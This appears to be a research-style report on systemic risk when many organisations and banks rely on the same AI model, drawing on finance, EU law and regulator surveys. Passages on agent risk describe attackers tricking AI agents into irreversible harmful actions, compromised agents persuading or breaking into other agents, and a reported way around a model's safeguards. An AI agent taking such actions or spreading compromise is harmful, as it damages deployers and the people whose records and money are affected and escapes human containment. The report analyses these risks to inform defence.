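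But even 0.53 is well below 1, so judges built on closely related models still made many different mistakes. The tests also gave every judge the same items, whereas real deployers add their own data and often have different tasks, which should make their errors overlap less. Bommasani and colleagues' mixed results for shared foundation models also suggest that sharing a model does not always lead to shared failures.

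Developers could also make their models more varied. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), many tasks can be done by equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Tieman and Markou tested a way to choose more varied models from those already available. They used a compression program to detect similarities in how 38 models put together their answers to open-ended questions. They then picked groups of five models that differed as much as possible and had each group vote on the answers to ten unrelated tests. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally able models.

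That means avoiding about one wrong answer in ten, which is useful but a small gain for the work of running five models. Tieman and Markou thought the gain was small partly because the models varied little, even though they came from 20 providers. Using several suppliers therefore protects better against outages than against shared errors.

Human review can catch errors that every model makes, if the reviewers think for themselves. Reed and colleagues warn that reviewers may gradually start approving whatever the AI suggests. If that happens, the organisations will seem to have independent checks while their decisions still depend on the model.

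### A better model may still do less harm

Organisations could avoid monoculture by using worse models, but this might do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders. If all the lenders use one model that wrongly rejects 2% of such applicants, the same 20 people will be refused by every lender, making 100 wrong rejections. If each lender instead uses its own model with an error rate of 5%, and the errors are independent, there will be about 250 wrong rejections, but almost certainly nobody will be refused by all five.

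The shared model is better if each rejection does about the same harm. It is worse if refusing one person everywhere does much more harm than spreading the same number of rejections across different people. The choice may be easier in medicine, where each patient usually gets one diagnosis from one hospital. Ten hospitals that share an excellent diagnostic model will probably harm fewer patients in total than ten that each use a different, poorer one, although those harmed may all have the same rare condition.

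Kim and colleagues found this trade-off in their simulated job market. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than a random mix of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. When all firms used the same randomly chosen model, hiring results were the worst of any AI-based method, so sharing a model made hiring worse when it brought no gain in accuracy.

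Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the decisions depend on one model. With many models, it could come from a complicated mix of rankings that nobody examines together. One repair to a shared model could also reach every deployer at once, as a bad update can, but someone has to look for the fault and be able to fix it.

### What researchers have not measured

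The most important missing evidence is about harm in real deployments. None of these studies counts the people whom several organisations wrongly turned away because those organisations relied on the same model. To count them, researchers would need to know which model and version each organisation used, how much its staff relied on the answers, and what happened to the same person at different organisations. They would also need to tell which decisions were wrong, which is much harder for a job application than for a multiple-choice question.

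Research has concentrated on whether different models make the same mistakes. A more basic question is how often one model fails a hospital, a bank and a software company in the same week after each has adapted it. Two companies that give the same model the same document should expect similar answers. Tests have not established how quickly those answers diverge as each company adds its own data, instructions and checks.

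Existing audits seldom show whether organisations that share a model will fail together. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that few researchers have studied what happens when several firms use the same one. Test results cannot fill this gap, because they leave out how people and markets react. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which AI agents chose among transport companies, and prices, capacity and ratings changed in response. The agents' first choices were extremely concentrated, but whether they stayed concentrated depended on the rules of the market, not on which models the agents used. A laboratory measurement of how often models agree could therefore overestimate or underestimate the lasting harm.

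## What carries over from banks to a shared AI model, and what does not?

Organisations that share an AI model can all suffer losses at once, much as banks with common exposures can, but they have no protection as general as bank capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause. However, a provider can repair a faulty model for all its users at once, which nobody could do with bad mortgages.

### From expected loss to expected harm

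Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turned the comparison into mathematics. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views. It deals with AI agents that can take actions such as making payments or changing records. They begin with the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed

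For an AI agent, they write:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity depends largely on how much of the harm people can undo. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the "blast radius", is the number of records, accounts or pounds an agent can affect. An agent that pays an insurer's claims could have the same expected loss as a bank loan.

| | Bank loan | Agent that pays claims |
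|---|---|---|
| Probability of trouble | 2% chance of default | 2% chance of a wrong payment |
| Share lost | 40% of the debt | 40% of the payment |
| Amount at stake | £100,000 owed | £100,000 the agent can pay out |
| **Expected loss** | **£800** | **£800** |

The longer an agent works unchecked, the more likely it is to take a harmful action. If each step has a 0.4% chance of being harmful, an agent that takes 12 steps before anyone looks has a 4.7% chance of taking at least one harmful step.

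The three factors also tend to get worse together, which bankers call wrong-way risk. An attacker who tricks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides evidence that would help people undo them, and may gain access to more accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative figures, an attack raises the chance of harm per step from 0.4% to 18%, the share of harm that people cannot undo from 15% to 75%, and the reach by a factor of 2.5. For a 12-step session with £1,000 normally at stake, expected harm rises from about £7 to about £1,700.

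Multiplying the long-run averages of the factors therefore underestimates the expected loss. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where attacks hit 3% of sessions, this method gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775.

### More deployments do not dilute a shared fault

A bank with thousands of unrelated small loans can predict its total losses quite well, because the bad surprises and the good ones largely cancel out. Variance measures how widely an outcome spreads around its average. Suppose the harm from each deployment of an AI model has a variance of 1. If the deployments fail independently, the average harm across *n* of them has a variance of 1/*n*. If any two deployments have a correlation of *ρ*, the formula becomes:

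variance of the average = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*

| Deployments | Variance if independent | Variance if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1009 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1, however many deployments there are. A thousand deployments spread the risk slightly less well than ten independent ones would. By the same arithmetic, Kohli's panel of nine AI models was equivalent to about two independent votes. Total harm also keeps growing, because ten times as many deployments with the same average harm do ten times as much damage.

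The correlation of 0.1 is only an example. Kohli measured 0.39 between different models that answered the same questions. But organisations that share a model give it different work, and nobody has measured how closely their failures correlate in practice.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated how much cover an agent needs for its recoverable losses at the 99% level. An agent working alone needed $2,245. In a group of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model, about five times as much.

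### The worst cases

Nagaraj and Lee's stronger result concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. In their model, each agent's own faults cause 0.15 units of harm on average. In 3% of periods, a fault in the shared AI model adds one more unit of harm at every agent, which brings the average harm per agent to 0.18 units.

In a very large group of agents, the separate faults average out, so the worst periods are the ones in which the shared fault strikes. It accounts for 3 percentage points of the worst 5%, or three-fifths of them. Expected shortfall is then 0.15 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.75 units per agent, and adding more agents does not reduce it. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15 as the group grew. For the worst 5% of periods, the floor is:

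floor = average harm from separate faults + harm from the shared fault × its probability ÷ 5%

The formula holds if the shared fault occurs in no more than 5% of periods. The danger is the same as in the example of 100 banks with the same property loans, where the average year looked fine but a rare bad year ruined most of the banks. Variance can understate this danger because many small surprises and one rare disaster can produce the same variance.

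### Can monitoring lower the floor?

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove this floor, but that reducing shared dependence on any one foundation model can lower it. Their argument depends on harm that nobody can undo, such as leaked medical records or a payment the bank cannot recall. They assume that review cannot stop an irreversible act and so does not change how often such acts happen.

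That leaves two remedies. A deployer can remove the agent's dangerous ability, or fewer agents can share the fault. In another of their examples, a catastrophic act counts as one unit of harm. Each agent has a 1% chance of committing such an act in an ordinary period and a 50% chance when the shared fault occurs, which again happens in 3% of periods. Expected shortfall in the worst 5% of periods is 0.304 if every agent shares the model and 0.157 if only half do.

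But the figure of 0.157 assumes that the models used by the other half of the agents have no shared fault. If those agents all move to a second model with an equally likely but independent fault, the floor falls only to about 0.26, because failures that hit half the agents become almost twice as common. Two popular models are still safer than one by this measure, but by much less than the simpler calculation implies.

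The assumption about review is also less strict than it sounds. Nagaraj and Lee object to relying on people to notice a problem afterwards, but they count mandatory approval as prevention, since the agent cannot complete the act alone. An insurer, for example, can require a person to approve any large payment before the agent sends it.

The paper acknowledges that its result weakens if review can stop some irreversible acts. A reviewer who catches 90% of them cuts the minimum level of that kind of harm by about 90%, but that may still not be enough at a large scale. In one of the paper's simulations, where reviewers could block such acts, about 660 a year still got through for every million sessions.

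The calculation also assumes that the shared fault strikes every agent in the same period. But if an AI model mishandles a rare type of document, one hospital may encounter it in March and another in June, and a provider that learns of the first case can protect the second hospital. A later version of the calculation includes the passage of time but still assumes that nothing people do while the agents are running affects how often irreversible acts occur. Monitoring is probably worth more than this theory implies when a fault appears at different organisations at different times.

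Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They say that estimating the real ones remains largely unsolved, since an organisation may have seen one failure or none across all its agents. They prove that a floor exists under their assumptions, but it could be too low to worry about or high enough to justify strict rules.

### Different models can still fail together

Varied models would not protect against every kind of joint failure. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that share no model but respond to one another's behaviour. If the agents copy their peers more under stress, their harm rises together. In the example, average harm is 0.17 but expected shortfall is 0.29. The traders who crowded into LTCM's strategy and the pedestrians who fell into step on the Millennium Bridge behaved similarly.

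The claim that AI agents copy one another more under stress is a conjecture. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for human professionals. The agents seem less inclined than the professionals to follow the crowd in ordinary conditions, but the experiment did not test them under stress, and their behaviour changed with their instructions.

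Contagion also carries over from banking. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that began in one group to about 20% of all agents.

The isolation has to cover conversation as well as computer access, because one agent can persuade another to do something harmful without breaking into it. Suppose each compromised agent breaks into 0.8 others on average and persuades another 0.4, and that persuaded agents also spread trouble by both routes. A security team that counted only the break-ins would consider the system safe, but the total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the agents.

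### AI has no counterpart to capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI has no equivalent of capital, which can offset any kind of financial loss. Deployers rely instead on "containment", which includes human review, ways to undo an action, limits on what an agent may do, and an off switch.

Each form of containment works only against particular harms. A backup can restore a deleted database, which an extra reviewer cannot do, but it cannot make a leaked file private again. Adding more of the same protection also helps less and less. In one simulation, the first unit of review reduced the near-worst loss at a rate of $4,056 per unit, but the rate had fallen to $589 by the time reviewers were covering most of what they could.

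The contrast is a little too sharp, because many AI errors cost only money. If a model wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer can pay it later with interest, and it can hold cash or buy insurance to cover such payments. Capital does not repair every harm in banking either, since it can keep a bank open but does not compensate a business that closed because it could not get a loan.

Even so, deployers have no single reserve that would help with a biased model, a three-hour outage and a leak of customer records. They have to prepare for each kind of failure separately, so they depend more than banks do on knowing what might go wrong. "Hold more capital" was useful advice in 2006 even from someone who knew nothing about mortgage securities. It is hard to think of equally useful advice that someone could give AI deployers without knowing what the model was likely to get wrong.

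### The losses do not add up to one number

In 2009 American regulators added up the possible losses of 19 banks and announced a total of about $600 billion. A supervisor cannot add up a wrong diagnosis, a leaked customer file and a day without a claims system, because there is no agreed rate for converting one into another. Nagaraj and Lee argue that fixing such a rate would hide a value judgement. They want deployers to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

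This rules out a direct equivalent of SRISK, which adds up every bank's shortfall of capital. It also makes it hard to rank models by the harm their failure would do, as the Basel Committee ranks banks. But a supervisor could still count the hours that hospitals went without a system or the claims that insurers wrongly refused, and compare each count across models. Banking supervisors likewise look at several measures before deciding how dangerous a bank is.

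### A faulty model does not cause a run

Depositors run because a bank cannot repay them all at once, so those who withdraw late may lose money. Each withdrawal makes things worse for the depositors who remain. A deployer that stops using a faulty model does not harm the others in this way, and may leave them with faster service.

Deployers also have no equivalent of the leverage limits that force banks to sell assets after losses. An insurer that discovers errors in its model does not have to respond in a way that makes the same model less accurate for a hospital. A shared AI fault therefore usually lacks the feedback loop that amplified mortgage losses, and its harm should stay closer to the size of the original error.

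There are exceptions. Deployers that all leave one provider can overload the next, as in the example of three providers that each had 20% spare capacity. If the deployers are banks or investment funds, an error in a shared model could make them sell the same assets, which would start the ordinary financial loop.

### Deployers usually know which model they use

In 2007 banks could not tell who would bear the mortgage losses, because the loans had passed through so many bundles and contracts. An organisation that buys access to a model directly generally knows the model's name and often the exact version. A supervisor could get a useful answer by asking for this information, without first valuing a complex security.

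Reliance on a model through other suppliers is harder to see. A hospital might buy appointment software from a company that uses a foundation model to read patients' messages. The hospital may never have heard of the model, and the software company could replace it without telling anyone. Two hospitals that chose different software to avoid a common exposure might still depend on the same model.

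Nagaraj and Lee suggest that an organisation keep a register of its agents that records which models, instructions, tools and passwords they share. Two otherwise identical agents are safer as a pair if they run on different models, and a register that lists only what each agent does would not show this difference. The fuller register would help an organisation find its own shared exposures, but not learn how many other organisations have the same ones.

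### A provider can withdraw a model everywhere at once

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for everyone within hours, whereas nobody could withdraw the mortgages that caused such losses in 2007. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on the night of 12 June 2026. The US government's order had barred only foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

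Withdrawing a shared model protects every deployer from a fault, but it is also a common shock, because they all lose the model at once. The government acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that a narrow weakness did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The shock can be unrelated to how deployers use the model. Fortune (2026) described European customers as collateral damage in a dispute between the American government and an American company. A deployer in Paris could have tested Fable 5 thoroughly on its own work and still lost access to it that night.

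The withdrawal probably did little damage to businesses. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, attributes this to how soon it came after the launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, on 9 June, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Hospitals would find it much harder to cope with losing a model they had relied on for a year. Forrester warned that the next suspension might not come so early, but thought that switching to a European or Chinese provider would only exchange one government's control for another's.

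A provider that finds a serious fault has to compare the harm from leaving the model running with the harm from turning it off. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 10,000, the right choice depends on whether doctors check its answers and what they would do without it, and the provider may not know either. A bank supervisor faces a similar choice when deciding whether to close a bank, but usually has detailed records of who would lose money.

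Repairing the model is less disruptive than withdrawing it, though a repair can introduce a new fault for everyone, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did. Providers can reduce this risk by giving an update to a small share of deployers first. If 5% receive a faulty update and the fault is found at that stage, the other 95% are unaffected.

Repairing the model also does not help people it has already harmed. The provider can correct the error that led insurers to reject valid claims, but each insurer still has to find those claims and pay them. A provider also cannot withdraw a model that organisations have downloaded and run on their own computers.

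### What "systemic risk" means in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", but it uses the term differently from finance. In finance, as Hacker and colleagues point out, the term refers to the breakdown of a whole system, whereas the AI Act starts from the abilities of one model.

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model on wider grounds, only one of which concerns computing power.

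Hacker and colleagues think it is a mistake to tie the Act's definition of systemic risk to the most advanced models, because finance researchers look for systemic risk in how the parts of a system interact. Suppose 300 insurers have tested one model carefully and keep using it for three years. Their shared exposure is as large in the third year as in the first, and perhaps larger if they trust the model more. But newer models will have overtaken it by then, so a fault that affects all 300 insurers may no longer count as systemic under the Act.

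The Act's definition covers risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that this most plausibly means risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others, which would exclude a risk that is equally high in old and new models. The definition would cover almost nothing if the whole category of risk had to be new, since older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks, and almost everything if the capability only had to be present in advanced models, since they all produce text.

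If better AI models make fewer false statements, it is hard to call these errors specific to the best models. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that asked models for references for systematic reviews of medical research. About 40% of GPT-3.5's references were false, compared with 29% of GPT-4's. But people may trust a better model more and check it less, so the harm could grow even as the error rate falls.

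The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these requires many organisations to depend on the same model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that even a specialised biological model meets many of the Act's criteria, partly because such models could make weapons easier to develop.

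Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria of their own:

- The harm affects a large part of a system.
- It goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals, for example because people lose trust in an institution.
- It may be irreversible.
- The system is so complex and interconnected that a failure can spread in ways nobody fully predicts.

They look for such risks at four levels: a single widely used model, several models that fail in the same way, the platforms that spread a model's output, and the institutions that use it. A social media platform can spread harmful output to millions of people, as happened when X's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent. An institution can build a model's errors into its routines. For example, a police force that sends patrols where a biased model predicts crime may record more crime there, which then seems to confirm the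 prediction.

These criteria are closer to the financial meaning, but they are very broad. Hacker and colleagues find that large-scale discrimination, false statements and environmental damage all meet them. The criteria exclude isolated errors, even serious ones, but they do not separate common exposure from other kinds of large-scale harm. For example, the emissions from running AI models would add up in much the same way if every organisation used a different model.

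There is also good reason for the AI Act to focus on advanced models, because a model that helps one person make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no company has built a product on it. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the extra duties to certain models, to spare small companies or to make the rule easier to apply. They want the law to state those limits separately, to avoid implying that older or smaller models cannot cause systemic harm. They would also remove the requirement for an impact on the EU market, which is a poor fit for damage to elections or fundamental rights.

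They think the EU's Digital Services Act handles this better. It places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced or old their technology is. A similar threshold for AI models would come closer to measuring common exposure, although user numbers alone would not show whether a model drafts birthday messages or decides insurance claims.

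*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) compares the usual safety tests and company policies for advanced AI with microprudential supervision, because each concerns one model or one decision to release it. Such tests can show whether a model has the knowledge to attack a computer network, but testing the model alone cannot show how many hospitals would have to stop work if it failed.

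## How do financial authorities treat banks' reliance on the same AI models?

Financial authorities now count shared AI models among the risks to financial stability, but so far they have mostly addressed only one part of the problem, the risk that an important technology supplier stops working. British and EU regulators can examine some of these suppliers directly, but neither the British list of them from November 2026 nor the EU's first list, from November 2025, includes a stand-alone developer of foundation models such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

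### How much financial firms rely on outside AI

The best figures on AI use come from a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that foundation models made up 17% of reported uses.

Firms have since bought more of their AI from outside. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports that suppliers provided 39% of firms' reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that matter most to a firm's business, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). These high-materiality systems fell from 16% to about 7% of all reported systems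 over the same two years, but their number rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled.

Firms know much less about suppliers' AI than about their own. While 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of AI they had built themselves, only 24% said the same of suppliers' AI, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. Dependence on critical suppliers is now a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and firms expect that share to reach 63% within three years.

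These figures measure reliance on outside suppliers in general, which could be spread across hundreds of companies. The 2024 survey came closer to measuring reliance on the same suppliers. The top three suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud companies, which rent out computing power, accounted for 73% of the cloud companies named. These shares count only how often firms named a supplier, not how important each use is.

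In 2026 the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. Hundreds of small firms may have bought the same model, and Borio's point was that institutions can be important as a group even when none is important alone. A supervisor who visited only the ten firms with the most systems could learn a lot but would miss any shared reliance among the small ones.

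The concentration will probably last. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a discussion group on AI in finance, attributed it to the characteristics of the AI business, according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*. Firms also watch one another, and BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the desire to stay competitive among their reasons for adopting AI. This recalls Crockett's remark that bankers fear being left behind.

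### Three worries that call for different remedies

The FSB's November 2024 report on AI listed separately three dangers that warnings about AI in finance often treat as one. Firms might make the same judgements, lose the same supplier, or have the same weakness to cyberattack. The report also listed a fourth concern, about poor models and data.

| Worry | What could happen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
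| Same judgements | Many funds sell the same bonds because their models rate them alike | Varied models, more capital, pauses in trading |
| Same supplier failing | Banks cannot process claims or payments until the service returns | Tested backups with enough spare capacity |
| Same cyber weakness | Attackers use one software flaw against many banks | Fast repairs, and barriers between systems |

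A remedy for one of these risks can make another worse. A bank that adds a second AI supplier is better protected against an outage, but it gives attackers another way in. If every bank moved to the most secure supplier, fewer attacks would succeed, but an outage would stop more banks. Many organisations had installed CrowdStrike's software to keep attackers out, for example, and a faulty update to it disabled millions of Windows computers. People had to repair each one by hand.

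On 18 November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). The study found that banks and asset managers can face shared risks from the same AI technology even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). This finding is more convincing for outages than for errors, since a model that misjudges borrowers may still read company reports well for a fund manager.

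The ECB study adds that a financial firm can be exposed to AI through its customers. A bank that uses no AI may still lose money if it has lent to companies whose business AI is changing. A list of the bank's own AI systems would not show this exposure.

### How the same judgements could cause a crisis

The most systematic account of the dangers is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). It examines which of 11 features of present-day AI could worsen each of five familiar sources of systemic risk: money that customers can withdraw faster than a firm can sell its assets, common exposure, links between firms, services with few substitutes, and leverage.

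The difficulty of monitoring AI affects all five sources. Concentration among a few suppliers and the similarity of models each affect four. In a shorter version with the same title, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) focus on these three features, along with excessive trust in AI and the speed at which it acts.

The full list ranks features by how many sources they affect, not by how severely they affect them. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature affecting only two sources could be more dangerous than one affecting four. Supervisors can use the list to decide where to look, but it contains no estimate of how likely any of these effects are.

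Much of the problem is older than AI. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies already have more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. But AI could spread a shared judgement to many more decisions. In experiments cited by Cecchetti and colleagues, people over-relied on advice they knew came from AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had. Other research found that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it make a mistake.

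A sudden loss of trust in a shared model could cause a run in a financial market. Suppose 30 funds have bought the same bonds because the same model rates them as safe. Prices stay high as long as nobody notices that the model is wrong. When someone publishes the error, all 30 funds have a reason to sell on the same day, and the first to sell will get the best price.

### Calmer markets and worse crises

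Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann's *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) examines how AI might affect crises. It models a crisis as a choice each firm makes after a shock: run, by selling its assets and hoarding cash, or stay, by holding on and continuing to trade. Each firm does better if it does what most others do, so it has to guess what they will choose.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to make this guess faster than people and to reach the same answer more often. After a small shock, the systems would soon decide to stay, and some would steady prices by buying what nervous investors were selling. After a shock big enough to threaten the firms' survival, each system would try to exit before the others. A crisis that used to take days or weeks might then take minutes or hours.

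In a simpler example, ten funds each hold £100 of the same bond after some bad news. A fund that sells now loses £4. A fund that holds loses £1 if most others hold, but £15 if most others sell. It should sell if it thinks the chance that most others will sell is above about 21%, because its expected loss from holding is then more than £4.

In one hypothetical case, the ten funds' managers disagree, and their estimates are spread evenly from 9 percentage points below the average to 9 points above it. In another, all ten funds use the same AI model, which gives them the average estimate.

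| Average estimate of the chance of a general sale | Funds that sell if estimates vary | Funds that sell if they share one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 25% | 7 | 10 |

With the shared model, none of the ten funds sells during minor shocks, but all ten sell when the estimate rises from 20% to 25%. A supervisor who watched the funds through several years of minor shocks would conclude that AI had made them steadier, and would be right about those years.

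Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction rests on strong assumptions. AI has to make the decision to sell, or people have to approve its advice without stopping to think. The systems must also assess the situation in much the same way, and each must be designed to protect its own firm, whatever happens to the market. The authorities also have to be too slow to interrupt the selling.

Few of these conditions seem to hold yet. In the 2024 British survey, only 2% of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously. In 2026, about 31% of systems were in operations and IT, where a mistake would not normally trigger a sale of bonds, and no other area had more than 11%. The trend is less reassuring. The ECB study cites Anthropic figures showing that, between January and August 2025, the share of task-oriented conversations on the Claude website in which people handed over the task rose from 27% to 39%. Most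 of those users were not trading bonds, so this is weak evidence about markets.

Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools can manage most of the systemic risk from AI if authorities adjust them. They would raise requirements for capital and easily sold assets to allow for faster runs and more cyberattacks, and improve circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too quickly. These changes would help with the risk that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, because a fund with more capital can wait and a pause gives people time to check the model. They would help much less with the loss of a supplier, since extra capital cannot restart a payment system. According to the shorter paper, supplier concentration and similar models "may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

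### Cyber risk without a shared model

The cyber worry differs from the other two because it applies just as much to banks that don't use AI. If AI helps an attacker find a flaw in software that 200 banks run, the banks' common exposure is the software, and AI only makes it easier to exploit. Banks that share a model face further risks, such as an attacker breaking into the provider and stealing data that belongs to many banks.

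In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that more sophisticated AI agents, and more capable models that anyone can download, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. It also thought AI was making financial firms more interconnected through common technologies and suppliers. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a separate ECB study, also covers the subject.

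Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, took the matter to the G20 on 31 August 2026. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes his warning that "risks associated with frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, "will not respect national borders". He was asking for attention from governments whose powers mostly end at their borders.

### How regulators can examine a supplier

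Until recently, a financial regulator worried about a cloud company could only question the banks that used it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, changed this. Each financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and give it to its supervisor. The EU's banking, insurance and markets regulators combine the registers to find the suppliers whose failure would do the most harm. They consider how many important firms rely on a supplier, what those firms use it for, and how easily they could replace it.

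One of the three regulators then becomes the lead overseer of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or let inspectors in, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion of annual revenue, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

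The recommendations are not binding, but the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, but this could cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. The threat would be most credible against a supplier that banks could easily replace, but such a supplier would probably not be critical.

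In Britain, the Treasury designates some suppliers as critical third parties. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them together. The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to suppliers the Treasury has designated. These suppliers must test how they would cope with disruption and report serious incidents. The regulators can require information, commission an expert review and direct a supplier to make changes. Sarah Breeden said that such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

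Both systems leave each bank responsible for choosing its suppliers and making backup plans. They add an authority that can see when many banks depend on the same supplier and can question that supplier about it.

### Has any foundation model provider been designated?

The Treasury's first four designations of companies as critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU's first list had 19 suppliers, including cloud, telecoms, data and consulting companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list.

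Google develops the Gemini models and sells access to them through its cloud business. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models and resell those of other companies. But the Treasury says that oversight covers only a supplier's specific systemic services, not its entire operations, so the designation of Google's cloud business does not necessarily extend to Gemini.

Many banks use a foundation model through one of these cloud companies, and regulators may be able to examine the arrangement through that company. They could ask whether it has enough computers to keep the model running. They would have much less say over the provider that trains the model, updates it and decides when to withdraw it. If the provider switches the model off, the cloud company can no longer offer it, even if all its machines are working.

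Cecchetti and colleagues state that regulating AI providers is beyond the scope of the EU's macroprudential authorities, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are outside the EU. DORA partly overcomes both obstacles. It applies to technology suppliers of any kind, and a critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there if financial firms are to keep using it. The regulators could therefore probably designate a large foundation model provider if enough banks came to depend on it directly. The Treasury also says it may add suppliers over time, though it expects the total to remain small.

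Designation would still deal mainly with outages and cyberattacks. Other financial institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to manage their investments and measure their risks, and many would be unable to see what they owned if it stopped working. The British regime is designed to prevent that. But many firms might also buy too much of a certain bond if Aladdin kept working and underestimated the bond's risk. Oversight of a supplier's resilience does not require regulators to look for that kind of error, and the same would be true of a foundation model that ran without interruption but assessed borrowers incorrectly.

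### Stress tests for AI

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank of England rejected the criticism in April (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Treasury agreed with the committee that AI brings significant opportunities but also risks (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). The Bank is now considering an AI stress test, but no authority seems to have published the results of one.

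The closest precedents concern cyberattacks. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that had got past their defences and damaged their main databases. The exercise was useful for judging each bank, but the banks planned their recoveries separately. If an attack hit them all through the same software, they might all need help from the same few specialists.

Ordinary stress tests are poorly suited to finding a shared fault in a model. As Cecchetti and colleagues point out, these tests often use a grid of how much each bank has lent to every other bank, which would not reveal a model that several of them share. To test for shared judgements, a supervisor could instead ask every bank what would happen if a model that many of them used to value office buildings had set the values 10% too high for a year. The supervisor would then add up the losses and check how many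 banks planned to sell offices, or loans secured on them, once they discovered the error.

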